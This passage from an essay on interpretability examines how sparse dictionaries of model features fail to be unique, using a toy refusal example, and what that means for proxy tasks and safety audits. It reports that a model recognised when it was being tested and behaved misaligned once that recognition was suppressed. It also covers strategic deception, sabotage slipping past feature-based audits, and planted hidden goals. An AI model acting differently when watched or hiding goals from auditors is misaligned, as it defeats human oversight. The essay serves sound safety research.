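Real dictionaries also rarely span exactly the same small subspace. The subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found behind unstable latents filled more than half of GPT-2's residual stream, and we would learn little about refusal in particular by removing that much of an activation.

### Judging a dictionary by its uses

Another response is to judge dictionaries by their usefulness instead of trying to determine which one is right. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a version of this view in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team no longer aims at complete reverse engineering. It judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because success at them should indicate progress towards a real safety goal.

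Their best argument comes from their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They often tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, and found this mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

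Nanda and colleagues also point to an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to argue for simple methods. Any direction that exposed the problem would have been enough for the audit, so the direction did not have to be unique.

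On this view, the researchers with dictionaries A and B should agree on a task, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare both dictionaries with a simple probe. If A and B perform equally well on the task, the researchers can use either.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. Suppose the test set contains requests about weapons and fraud but not malware. Detectors based on A's refusal latent and on B's first two latents both get a perfect score, even though the first also detects malware requests and the second misses all of them.

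Nanda and colleagues recognise this danger. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model when it writes "I should lie now" but misses strategic deception. They recommend looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal and testing on other kinds of data, but this helps only with differences that someone thinks to test. A forum essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that once researchers compete on a performance measure, work that improves understanding without improving the score will disappear.

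Méloux and colleagues share the pragmatic aim but want controls. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found activity that seemed related to the photographs. An explanation that looks useful may be a similar accident if the same method would also have produced one for a network with random weights.

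### Preferring the shorter description

Some researchers still want a rule that selects one decomposition, and they propose using description length instead of sparsity. The rule selects the description of the activations that needs the fewest bits at a given accuracy. An event with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to describe, so common events need fewer bits than rare ones.

This can break ties that the number of active latents cannot. In an earlier example, the activation $(2, 1)$ had two codes with two active latents each:

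$$(2, 1) = 2d_1 + d_2 = d_1 + \sqrt2\, d_3.$$

Suppose the three latents are active equally often, so that naming the active pair takes the same number of bits in both codes. When active, $d_1$ has strength 1 with probability 1/2 and strength 2 with probability 1/16, $d_2$ has strength 1 with probability 1/2, and $d_3$ has strength $\sqrt 2$ with probability 1/4. Describing the strengths takes $4 + 1 = 5$ bits in the first code and $1 + 2 = 3$ bits in the second, so the second is shorter. The L1 penalty was also lower for the second, but there is no obvious reason to add up the strengths instead of, say, their squares. Description length has a clearer justification, and it can also include the extra bits needed to describe a larger dictionary.

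Now apply the rule to refusal. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful requests about weapons, 1% about fraud and 1% about malware, always with the same strength. We only have to describe which latents are active. If we describe each latent separately, one that is active on a share $p$ of prompts costs, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per prompt. Dictionary A costs $H(0.03) + 3H(0.01) \approx 0.44$ bits and dictionary B costs $3H(0.01) \approx 0.24$. B also has fewer latents, so description length favours B.

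But the difference comes from encoding the latents separately. In A, the refusal latent is active exactly when one of the other three is, so a code that used this fact would need no bits for the refusal latent. The description length would then be about 0.24 bits for either dictionary. We can therefore use description length to choose between A and B only after deciding what kind of code to use. Preferring B is also awkward because the later layers use only the sum, which A represents with one latent and B divides among three.

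There are more general reasons to doubt that simplicity will always single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a symmetry of the model turns one explanation into another that is equally minimal. Any rule that respects the symmetry must rate the two equally. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by three of the same researchers, raises the concern that one extra node seems a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. The paper compares the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system using different quantities but make identical predictions.

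What counts as short may also depend on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what they want to do with it. Someone who already has a concept of refusal might find A simpler, but someone who must write separate policies for weapons, fraud and malware might prefer B.

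### When does the choice matter?

Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different degrees of uniqueness. A linear classifier needs the activations only up to an invertible linear change, since its weights can compensate for the change. Steering may need only the right subspace. Editing one piece of knowledge without affecting others requires identifying the individual directions. They propose this as a starting point and leave open how much uniqueness each task needs in practice.

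In the refusal example, we can make the model refuse more often by adding a multiple of $(1, 1, 1)$, and check the result and its side effects without deciding between A and B. We can also detect a known behaviour with either dictionary if labelled examples cover the cases we care about. But the choice matters if we want the model to answer a bank's questions about fraud and still refuse requests about weapons. Removing A's refusal latent would stop both kinds of refusal, while removing B's fraud latent would stop only the fraud refusals.

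Non-uniqueness causes the most trouble for claims that a complete list of features contains nothing dangerous. One example is enough to show that some direction controls refusal, and it remains valid whatever other dictionaries contain. But inspecting one dictionary can't show that *no* dangerous feature exists, because another dictionary in the equivalence class might contain a dangerous latent that the first splits into harmless-looking parts.

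If we label B's latents by the texts that activate them, we might call them "weapons", "fraud" and "malware", which are ordinary topics. An auditor reading these labels would not find a feature for refusal, even though removing the three latents together stops every refusal. If the behaviour had been sabotage, the auditor could have missed it in the same way and cleared the model.

This problem would shrink if good dictionaries converged on one list of features. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features predicts this when its conditions hold, and Song and colleagues hope better training will achieve it, but an auditor cannot currently assume convergence. Even a unique list would not be enough if it left part of the activation unexplained, or if the dangerous behaviour depended on how harmless features interact.

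In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to provide such guarantees. Wiblin, introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, describes a more modest hope that researchers will pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and use other techniques to fill the gaps. This is a sensible way to think about imperfect tools, but the percentage of concepts found depends on how we count them. For example, someone who has found how the model refuses requests about weapons and fraud has found two of B's three refusal latents, but not A's single one.

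Measuring a detection rate avoids this counting problem. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. If auditors repeated this with many models, they could report how often they found the planted goal with a given set of tools. That rate would not depend on which dictionary was correct, though it might overestimate how often auditors would find goals that nobody planted.
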